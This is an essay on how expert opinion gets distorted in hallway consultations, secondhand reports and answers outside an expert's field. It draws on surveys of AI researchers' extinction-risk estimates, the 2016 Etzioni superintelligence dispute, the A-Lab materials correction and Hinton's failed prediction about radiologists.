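Suppose the forecaster asks the chemist, "Do you think AI will find a room-temperature ammonia catalyst?" She has left out the 2035 deadline and the fact that she means laboratories where software plans the experiments and robots run them. When the chemist hears "AI", he will probably picture whatever AI tool he last used.

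A colleague's quick opinion of AI may be a poor guide. In April 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than most people would guess, and that it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024 when asked. He was responding to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had contrasted the free voice mode, which fumbles very easy questions, with OpenAI's most expensive coding model. A chemist who had tried only the voice mode could give an honest opinion of "AI" that was about two years out of date.

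People's opinions of AI depend on what they have heard about a system as well as which one they used. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six language models, and found that their ratings reflected what they expected of the model more than how it performed. The participants were ordinary users. Chemists might be better at ignoring what they have heard, but there is no obvious reason to expect this on a subject outside their own field.

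Following AI professionally doesn't fully solve the problem. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel of AI specialists how well the best model would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 33% by the end of 2030, but a model reached that score soon after the survey closed. The score is rough because there were only 15 problems, of which the model solved five.

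When the question is about risk, the answer often leaves out what kind of thing the expert assumes an AI system is. Field found that the beliefs of the AI experts he surveyed fell into two clusters. Experts in one saw future AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved system, while those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. An AI researcher who is asked in a corridor whether AI could cause a catastrophe will answer about whichever kind of system they have in mind. They are unlikely to say which, because they take it for granted that AI is like that.

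No study of hallway consultations about AI seems to exist, but surveys give some idea of how much a question's wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers should be close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

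The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the first told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the second came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They found another gap by changing only the format of the task question. Researchers asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed future years put the same point 34 years away.

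Even professional survey writers can lose track of what they asked. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, examines a report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. According to the report, the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a scenario called "rapid", but the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would *choose* "rapid" in 2030.

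The chance of rapid progress and the chance that a panel will report it differ when a forecaster doubts the panel. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to see it mistakenly 20% of the time if it doesn't. She should then give a 36% chance that the panel will say "rapid", because 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 is about 0.36. This is the chance of a panel verdict, which differs from the share of members who vote for it, and a footnote in the report confused those two as well. One respondent, a superforecaster (a generalist with a measured record of accurate forecasts in tournaments), admitted that he had answered the wrong version of the question. The institute corrected the wording and maintained that its main findings, which had other support, still stood.

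These researchers and panellists answered in writing, with definitions in front of them. The chemist has a sentence he half heard while looking for the milk. Unlike them, he can ask what she means. The Denver hospitalists could also ask, and usually did, but half of them still ended up with bad information.

That figure of one half shouldn't be applied to AI. It comes from a setting where a second doctor could examine the patient that afternoon, whereas nobody can yet check a claim about 2035. The asker and adviser were also both doctors. A forecaster and a chemist share much less vocabulary, which probably makes misunderstandings more common. On the other hand, a general question about technology doesn't depend on a medical chart, where one overlooked line can overturn the answer. I expect the misunderstandings to outweigh this advantage, but the Denver data can't show whether they do.

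A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could ask some chemists the question as a forecaster would in a corridor, give others a full briefing and a day with current systems before asking them, and compare the answers.

### A dismissal of the wrong question

The forecaster can allow for a misunderstanding without knowing whether one happened. She originally lowered her estimate from 40% to 20% after the chemist called the claim impossible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he answered a different question, such as whether a chatbot could think up the catalyst by itself, and that he would call that impossible 90% of the time, whether or not her own claim is true.

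If her claim is true, he dismisses what he heard with a probability of

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%

and if it is false, with a probability of

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85%

Of 100 claims like hers, 40 are true and 60 are false. He dismisses 24 of the true ones and 51 of the false ones, so 24 of the 75 claims he dismisses are true. Her confidence in the claim should therefore fall from 40% to 32%, less than half as far as before.

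She can reach the same number another way. Because he dismisses the other question so readily, a dismissal is a hint that he misunderstood. After hearing one, she should think there is a 60% chance that he answered the wrong question and a 40% chance that he answered the right one. If he answered the wrong one, she has learned nothing and stays at 40%. If he answered the right one, she should move to 20%. The weighted average is 32%.

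If he *doesn't* dismiss the claim, the chance that he misunderstood her matters little. Her belief should rise to 64%, compared with 70% if she were sure he had understood, because a chemist who had misunderstood her would nearly always have said no. But if she asks whether AI will "help" with catalysts and he says yes, thinking of literature searches, his answer gives her little evidence about 2035.

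All of these rates are invented, including the 50%, which resembles the Denver figure only by coincidence. Instead of guessing at the 50%, she can ask him, "What were you picturing the AI doing?" His answer would take ten seconds and would move her estimate to about 20% or back to 40%.

### What quick questions are good for

Doctors know about these problems but still consult each other informally. Kuo and colleagues found that 70% of the primary care doctors they surveyed had taken part in at least one informal consultation in the previous week. The doctors used these consultations to choose tests and treatments and to decide whether a patient needed a formal consultation. Burden stopped giving informal consultations and prefers to see the patient, but she told Today's Hospitalist that they are better than nothing in places without specialists, such as rural areas.

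*Transforming healthcare delivery*, an evaluation of a telephone service called Virtual Hallway, gives some idea of what hallway consultations save. Family doctors and nurse practitioners reported that 84% of 608 calls to specialists had avoided the need for a referral. When the patient still needed a referral, 87% said the call had improved it. These are the callers' own reports, and no second specialist examined the patients who were not referred, so an error of the Denver kind would have gone unnoticed. The figure for improved referrals is less affected by this problem because those patients went on to see a specialist.

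An informal conversation can also reveal things that never reach a journal. Chemists seldom publish the catalysts that didn't work. A chemist in a coffee queue might mention that his old group spent two years on the family of materials the forecaster is excited about, and gave up because the catalyst fell apart within days. He might add that he doesn't trust a certain laboratory's measurements, which he would be unlikely to put in writing. Keeping a record makes testimony easier to check, but it can also make people less candid. The forecaster should care much more about the two years of failure than about the chemist's opinion on 2035, because she couldn't have found that evidence elsewhere and it doesn't depend on what he thinks AI is.

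Sometimes a brief remark settles a matter, if it comes from the one person who knows the relevant fact. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied in a short post that the model had found existing papers with the solutions. "Open" on his site meant that he didn't know of a solution. But his post was about those ten problems, and anyone who took it as a forecast of what AI could do would have been badly wrong, since AI systems proved major open results in 2026.

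A quick remark can also start a proper inquiry. In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, reported that its robotic, AI-guided laboratory, A-Lab, had made about 40 new inorganic materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon posted on X that the paper had very serious problems. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, read his posts and proposed a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) appeared within four months. Unlike someone asked a quick question in a hallway, Palgrave had a paper and its data to examine. He concluded that A-Lab had probably discovered nothing new. Two thirds of the predicted materials, he said, were ordered versions of compounds that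 chemists already knew in a disordered form.

The A-Lab team first defended its results, but later published a correction in *Nature*, *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged the concerns about novelty and about how they had identified the compounds. According to Briefly's summary of the notice, *Author correction*, "novel" now means new to the team's prediction platform and not necessarily new to science, which concedes much of Palgrave's point. The summary also reports that a manual re-analysis, checked by reviewers, confirmed the platform's conclusions for 36 of 40 reported successes and left four undecided. A reader who had accepted everything in Palgrave's first posts would have been largely right about the novelty but probably too harsh about the chemistry.

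## Secondhand reports of what experts think

Anyone who doubted Palgrave's criticism of A-Lab could read his posts and then the paper they criticised. The official in the ammonia story could not check the chemist's opinion this way. The chemist's "I doubt it" had become "impossible" in the official's notes, although nobody lied and each person changed only a few words.

Courts exclude many secondhand reports as hearsay, but public debate has no similar rule, and most people learn what AI experts think through retellings they can't trace. Two popular claims about AI researchers can be traced, because the surveys behind them are public. One is that experts see no threat from superintelligent AI, and the other is that half of them see at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

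### The 2016 dispute over superintelligence

In September 2016 MIT Technology Review published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. Etzioni was responding to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had argued that machines far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom had cited surveys that together gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Etzioni thought the surveys poorly reflected leading researchers' views, partly because some respondents had simply attended a conference in Thessaloniki or belonged to the Greek AI association.

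He therefore ran his own. In March 2016 the AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers, sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) answered. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), a summary by a research group that runs its own surveys of AI researchers, gives the results as percentages, which convert to these numbers of people:

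| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported that 92.5% of the respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon", his own phrase, which did not appear in the question. The subtitle made a stronger claim, that few of the people who should really know "believe AI is a threat to humanity". The text of the article was more careful than its headline and included the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI.

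Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell, a computer scientist, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had never asked about a threat. Someone can expect superintelligence in forty years and worry about it now, as many people worry about the later effects of climate change. Russell, who was worried, had answered "more than 25 years" and then found his answer counted as a dismissal of the risk. Bostrom's answer would have been counted the same way, since he had written that his own surveys gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

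Only the 20 fellows who answered "never" gave an answer that rules out a danger from superintelligence, so the survey shows at most that a quarter of those who replied saw no such danger. The 54 who chose "more than 25 years" could have held any view about the danger.

An earlier survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had asked about bad outcomes. It questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most cited AI researchers, of whom 29 replied. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the respondents in that group gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That is substantial concern, although "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than extinction. Etzioni had a larger sample of leading researchers, but he had not asked them about bad outcomes.

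Etzioni's article also printed some of the fellows' comments. One unnamed fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him "the 'Donald Trump' of AI". In his 2 November 2016 response to the reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting this and said that Bostrom had accepted an earlier apology by e-mail. He thought the two sides also agreed that claims about AI risk need data, which his article had offered, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He left their other differences for time to settle and did not address the objection that his question never mentioned a threat.

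The correction spread less widely than the claim. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* sums up the experts' opinion as "Not much". It presents Etzioni's phrase about the horizon as the view of 92% of the respondents, and it repeats the insult without the apology. By late 2019 the original article had a softer title, which said most experts thought AI less of a threat "than you might think", but this was still a claim about threat.

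Forty-four of the fellows had given their names, and the article listed a few of the famous ones, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It did not say how any of them had answered, so a reader could easily have taken Hinton for a sceptic. He has since put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

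### "Half of AI researchers"

In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the site Warp News, Sundin says it is untrue that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Sundin names the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those who repeated the claim.

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which had 738 respondents, each of whom received only some of the questions. One question asked how probable it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 162 answers was 10%, which is where "half" and "10%" come from. The questionnaire told respondents that many of the questions involved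 substantial uncertainties and asked for their "current best guesses". So about 80 people guessed 10% or more, for an event that includes futures in which humans survive but permanently lose power.

Sundin was right to be suspicious of such limited evidence, but the claim had better support after Grace and colleagues repeated the question in their larger survey of October 2023. Each of the 2,778 respondents received one of three questions about extinction, and nearly all of them also answered a more general question about how human-level machine intelligence would turn out in the long run.

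| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming human-level AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall, yet researchers gave it a higher median. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers. It may be easier to imagine an extinction when the question supplies a cause. A writer can truthfully report either "half" or "fewer than two in five" from the same survey, provided they include the question.

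About 20,000 researchers received an invitation, so roughly one in seven took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes interviews with some who were unhappy with the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined after reading the questions because many seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the e-mail, as she usually does with such requests, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply.

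Grace and colleagues answer Mitchell well by showing that most groups responded at similar rates and that seniority had little effect on how people rated the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Dietterich's complaint is harder to answer, because if researchers who find the question alarmist tend to decline, the results will overstate the field's worry even when respondents match the field in age, rank and country. Whether AI researchers are the right people to ask is a separate question. An accurate version of the claim would be that between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers who answered in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction.

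### What researchers think in 2026

The 2023 survey seems to be the newest large one with published answers to these questions. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and wrote in its *FAQ* that the results would be out soon. But in November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still compared 241 language models' answers to the extinction question with those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023.

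A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., March 2026), reports the views of 4,260 researchers. The answers date from June and July 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew (2025) noted when an early version came out. Of the 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% were about existential risk, compared with 10.6% about malicious use, 9.9% about misuse and 8.8% about misinformation.

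O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities. They object that the 2023 survey treated its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its format revealed little about how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. The first objection is reasonable. The second seems less fair, because Grace and colleagues published the full range of answers, from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism, though headlines usually leave that range out.

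Opinion about the speed of AI development seems to have changed. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress than at the time while 39% chose faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys used different questions and samples, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

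In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools that would make it possible to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask for a slowdown, though someone summarizing the statement in a hurry could easily report that they did.

Comparisons over time can mislead because the results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same extinction question. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. According to the paper, the main reasons probably include who chose to come, a small change to the wording and two years of AI progress. Researchers may well have become more worried about extinction since 2023, but a high number from a self-selected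 audience wouldn't show that, and nobody appears to have published a better measure.

### How a report changes as people repeat it

Etzioni used data on when experts expected superintelligence to support a headline about whether they considered it a threat. Karanam did something similar in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with the University College London survey, on which she had worked. Her title continues, "Our survey suggests not". But the survey asked for people's single greatest worry, and someone who worries most about misinformation may also worry about extinction.

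Grace and colleagues had asked researchers directly how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. For each one, more than 30% answered "substantial" or "extreme", including for a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals. False information ranked highest, at 86%. The most common worries were therefore fairly similar in the two surveys, and the 3% and 30% figures could describe the same researchers. Karanam's text is better than her title, since she writes that the 3% isn't the full story and that a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

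Confidence levels also get lost. Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists, when surveyed, saw "a 5% chance" of people losing control of AI and dying out as a result. This makes the 5% sound like a shared estimate, but it was the median of very different opinions. It was also the median for a different question, since the one about losing control had a median of 10%. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language technology, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. *Survey*, an item on the site Improve the News, reported that 36% "fear" such a catastrophe, but people can find an outcome plausible without fearing it.

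The same loss happened to the chemist's remark. Suppose he would say "I doubt it" about 90% of false claims and 70% of true ones, since it is easy to say. Hearing those words should lower the forecaster's estimate of the probability that the claim is true from 40% to 34%. If she is told instead that he said "impossible", a word she thinks he uses more selectively, she lowers it to 20%.

A secondhand report can leave out the condition on a forecast and so attribute to experts a forecast they didn't make. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

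Secondhand reports can also leave out a forecast's time frame. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits the decade, so someone who reads only that can't tell whether he meant the next ten years or any time in the future.

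A secondhand report can give a survey's year, probability threshold, wording and condition in a single sentence. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that in a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome, conditional on AI that can outperform humans on all tasks.

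When a secondhand report omits the original source, readers can't check that source for other details the report left out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI researchers estimate a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years, and cites Wikipedia. The figure comes from a question that 655 people answered in 2023. The median answer was 5%, and a minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists famous people's estimates, including 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His estimate, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes it, was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does warn that people define "doom" differently, but readers would need the original remarks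 to find out what each person meant.

### Which opinions get repeated

An accurate report of expert opinion can still mislead, because someone chose it from several that were available. Grace and colleagues list the results of other surveys alongside their own. In a 2022 study, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. In a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. Depending on the impression they want to give, a writer can quote 0.38% or 10%, which is 26 times as high.

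Selection also affects who gets quoted. The passage in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that carefully reports the 38% figure argues that the field broadly agrees about the danger. It quotes Yoshua Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who are all worried, but no sceptic such as Yann LeCun, whose estimate is given as below 0.01% in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

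The 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered one writer's list of AI researchers with a rival list of eminent researchers who had made strong statements about risk or a coming singularity. Both lists were easy to fill because there were thousands of researchers to choose from. Such a list can refute the claim that no serious researcher worries about AI, since one name would be enough, but it can't show what most researchers think.

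The ammonia example shows how much selection can matter. One chemist's "impossible", which he would say of 80% of false claims and 30% of true ones, took the forecaster from 40% to 20%. Now suppose that a colleague asks three chemists, whose answers are independent, and tells her only that "a chemist I spoke to called it impossible". He would say this whenever at least one of the three dismissed the claim. If the claim is true, the probability of that is

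1 − 0.7³ = 66%

and if it is false, the probability is

1 − 0.2³ = 99%

The likelihood ratio is about 0.66, compared with 0.38 for a single chemist, so her estimate should fall from 40% to only 31%. The more chemists the colleague asks, the less his report tells her:

| Chemists asked | At least one dismissal if the claim is true | At least one if it is false | Her estimate after hearing of "a dismissal" |
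|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 66% | 99% | 31% |
| 5 | 83% | nearly 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 97% | nearly 100% | 39% |

The reduction comes from how the colleague chose what to repeat. If he had asked three chemists and passed on one answer at random, her estimate should still be 20%. She often won't know how he chose or how many people he asked, but she can find out by asking him what the others said. If all three dismissed the claim, her estimate should drop to 3%. If two did, it should be 25%. If only one did, the other two answers outweigh the dismissal, and she should raise her estimate to 75%.

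## Experts in one field judging questions that need several

An accurately quoted remark can still deserve little weight if the speaker was in no position to judge the question. In November 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. His words are on video, and few people knew more about the software he had in mind. But whether the world would still need radiologists also depended on hospitals, insurers and regulators, and on what radiologists do when they aren't looking at scans.

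Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for judging questions in a field where one lacks competence. Hinton's advice is a good test of Ballantyne's argument because ten years have passed and the results are known.

### Why trespassing is a problem

In Ballantyne's account, an expert has a field's evidence and the skills to interpret it, so someone who takes on a hybrid question can lack another field's evidence, its skills, or both. Suppose an AI researcher predicts that software will soon find a cheap ammonia catalyst. She may know how to analyse experiments but not have seen the data on past catalysts, or she may have read every paper about them but be unable to tell a real result from a contaminated sample. Most likely, she lacks both the evidence and the skills.

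Ballantyne argues that an expert who notices she lacks some of the knowledge a question requires has a reason to lower her confidence. The gap casts doubt on how she formed her belief but isn't evidence that her prediction is false, and her listeners should treat it the same way. For example, a forecaster who learns that a chemist's "impossible" was mostly a guess about robots should move back towards the estimate she held before she spoke to him, but not past it, because a poorly informed denial isn't evidence that the claim is true.

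Ballantyne argues that an expert who knows a question is hybrid already has grounds to doubt that her own field's test is reliable on it. He is answering the objection that one field's evidence is sometimes enough, just as a mechanic who runs a reliable five-minute test on an engine can skip a second test that takes hours, even though he doesn't know what it would show. Ballantyne doesn't work out how far the expert's confidence should fall.

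She has options other than silence. She can learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when scientists announced that free will was an illusion. She can make a conditional claim, for example that software will find the catalyst if laboratories can test a million materials a year. She can also investigate whatever she likes, since Ballantyne objects only to confident opinions. But adding "I'm no chemist" doesn't help much. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that a court witness who makes such a disclaimer is still trespassing. Jurors who have just heard a witness's credentials can't easily forget them, and podcast listeners probably can't either.

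### Who draws the borders

Ballantyne examines three defences that a trespasser might offer. Each would work if true, but he thinks people rarely have good reason to believe it is.

One defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is a sound reason to ignore astrologers, even though they have techniques that outsiders lack. But people are quick to think the same of respectable fields. Many philosophers from other specialities have told Ballantyne, who works on the theory of knowledge, that the Gettier problem, a well-known puzzle in his speciality, is a complete waste of time.

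In his reply on Noahpinion, *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who gets to decide who counts as an expert. Members of an expert community recognise one another's expertise and deny outsiders the right to question it. Smith thinks a community can occupy intellectual territory this way without deserving it, and he calls this squatting. His examples include string theory, whose supporters repeatedly promised tests that never came, and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, whose members cited one another's papers, won Nobel prizes and, in his view, gave very bad advice during the financial crisis.

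Smith also doubts one of Ballantyne's examples. Philosophers of religion accuse the biologist Richard Dawkins of trespassing, but Dawkins had worked mainly on religion for at least a decade. Several of Smith's readers told him that many religious studies scholars think the *philosophers* are the trespassers.

Smith is right that a field's members shouldn't be the final judges of whether their field knows anything. But by his own account, most of the people who exposed string theory and freshwater economics worked in adjacent fields, so they understood what they were criticising. He also points to a better test than reputation, which is whether experts can predictably make useful things happen and tell other people how to do the same, as chemists can. By that test, a chemist's views on existing catalysts deserve respect, but nobody, chemist or computer scientist, has yet earned the same respect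 for forecasts about AI-run laboratories in 2035.

Experts can also defend such a judgement by saying that their own evidence settles the question. Sometimes it does, as when a virologist has good grounds for saying that one necessary step in an attack would not work. Ballantyne objects that if anyone had such strong evidence, it would be odd for informed people to still be arguing.

### Whether skills carry over

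Ballantyne expects most trespassers to offer the remaining defence, which is that their skills transfer to the other field. On this view, a physicist who reasons well about physics can reason well about anything. Psychologists have found that transfer is unreliable, and even if the physicist's skills did transfer, the physicist would still lack the other field's evidence.

In a 1908 experiment, repeated in 1941, schoolboys tried to hit a target under water. Those who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer tries to adjust when the depth changed. The new task was almost the same as the old one, and people often fail when the task changes more. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street often couldn't solve similar problems on paper. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine often failed to solve it again when experimenters rewrote it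 as a puzzle about war.

Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. Researchers gave pupils some ordinary mathematics problems and included one that described a ship with 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, then asked how old the captain was. About three quarters of the pupils gave a number, and one boy explained that the problem was easy because he only had to add.

In the most relevant of these studies, from 1991, the psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked professional historians and high school students to explain events at the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution, from fragmentary and inconsistent documents. Specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the students. The historians' habit of asking who wrote a document, and why, was useful outside their own periods but didn't fully replace knowledge of the period.

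Most of the other evidence comes from studies of children and puzzles, so it can't show how much of a computer scientist's skill carries over to medicine or economics. Smith complains on Noahpinion that Ballantyne offers little beyond the underwater shooting study, which is unfair, since Ballantyne describes at least four others. But Smith is right that how much skill carries over will depend on the two fields.

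An expert's track record in the new field would be better evidence than any general theory of how expertise transfers. If a classical pianist who had never studied jazz said he could play it like Oscar Peterson, to use Ballantyne's example, we would ask to hear him play.

Experts who judge questions outside their field may not think to test themselves. Ballantyne cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that people who know little about a subject tend to lack the knowledge needed to notice this. If that holds for these experts, advice to be less confident will mostly reach the careful ones, who need it least, and listeners will keep hearing from the less careful ones.

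### When outsiders have something to add

Noah Smith also complains that Ballantyne counts the harms of trespassing but not the benefits. Smith cites a study in which researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make people less reluctant to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group thought of more novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. In a similar case, the drug company Eli Lilly posted 21 problems its chemists had failed to solve on a website for anyone to try. Outsiders, including a lawyer, solved more than a third.

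This is good evidence for letting outsiders make suggestions, but much weaker evidence for trusting their judgments, because Eli Lilly's chemists could check each proposed solution and reject the bad ones, whereas nobody can check an outsider's forecast about 2035 in time to use it.

Some experts who judge questions outside their own field are hardly outsiders. A blood specialist in charge of a patient's care can reasonably reject a cancer specialist's recommendation of a bone marrow transplant because the patient can't absorb enough food to get through one. She doesn't claim to know more about cancer, but she knows enough to follow the advice, and she knows something about the patient that the adviser hadn't considered. It seems wrong to call this trespassing, and much of the cooperation in hospitals and on building sites works the same way. Whether someone counts as an outsider depends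 on how far the two fields overlap on the particular question. Machine learning and radiology overlap a great deal on how to recognise a tumour in an image, but very little on how many doctors a hospital will hire.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley agree that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they argue that outsiders also need to know whose opinions to take seriously and when to be cautious about dissenting, a sense that people develop through long experience of a subject and that outsiders almost always lack. An outsider could read the same papers as an insider and still not know which ones insiders privately distrust.

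Ballantyne recommends that experts who answer questions outside their field work with colleagues from the other field. If such a colleague tests your answer and thinks it sounds right, your view becomes more reasonable. A hallway consultation is a less thorough version of this. The forecaster in the coffee queue was doing what Ballantyne recommends, but with too little time and information. Ballantyne admits in a footnote that an outsider may not be able to tell whether the colleague is representative of the field.

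### Hinton and the radiologists

The radiologist Kawthalkar quotes Hinton's remark in *Should I have become a radiologist?* Hinton compared radiologists to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down, and said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Hinton allowed ten years at most. That period ended in November 2026.

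The economist Gans was in the audience and found the argument compelling at the time. Two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, were on stage, and neither objected. Sutton nods in the video, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

Radiologists remain in demand. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a shortage of radiologists.

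| US radiology | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Training places offered in 2025 | 1,208 | Mousa |
| Average pay in 2025 | $571,000, up 9% in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Job postings in May 2026 | 7,469 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Radiologists' case loads, 2018 to early 2025 | Up 25% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnosis of images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside it. Gans and his co-authors later discussed the remark in their book *Prediction Machines*. After looking into what radiologists do, they listed five roles that people would keep at least in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine.

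Much of the evidence Hinton lacked already existed in 2016. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. One of her readers objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides interpret images. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans much faster, but doctors ordered more of them. Imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

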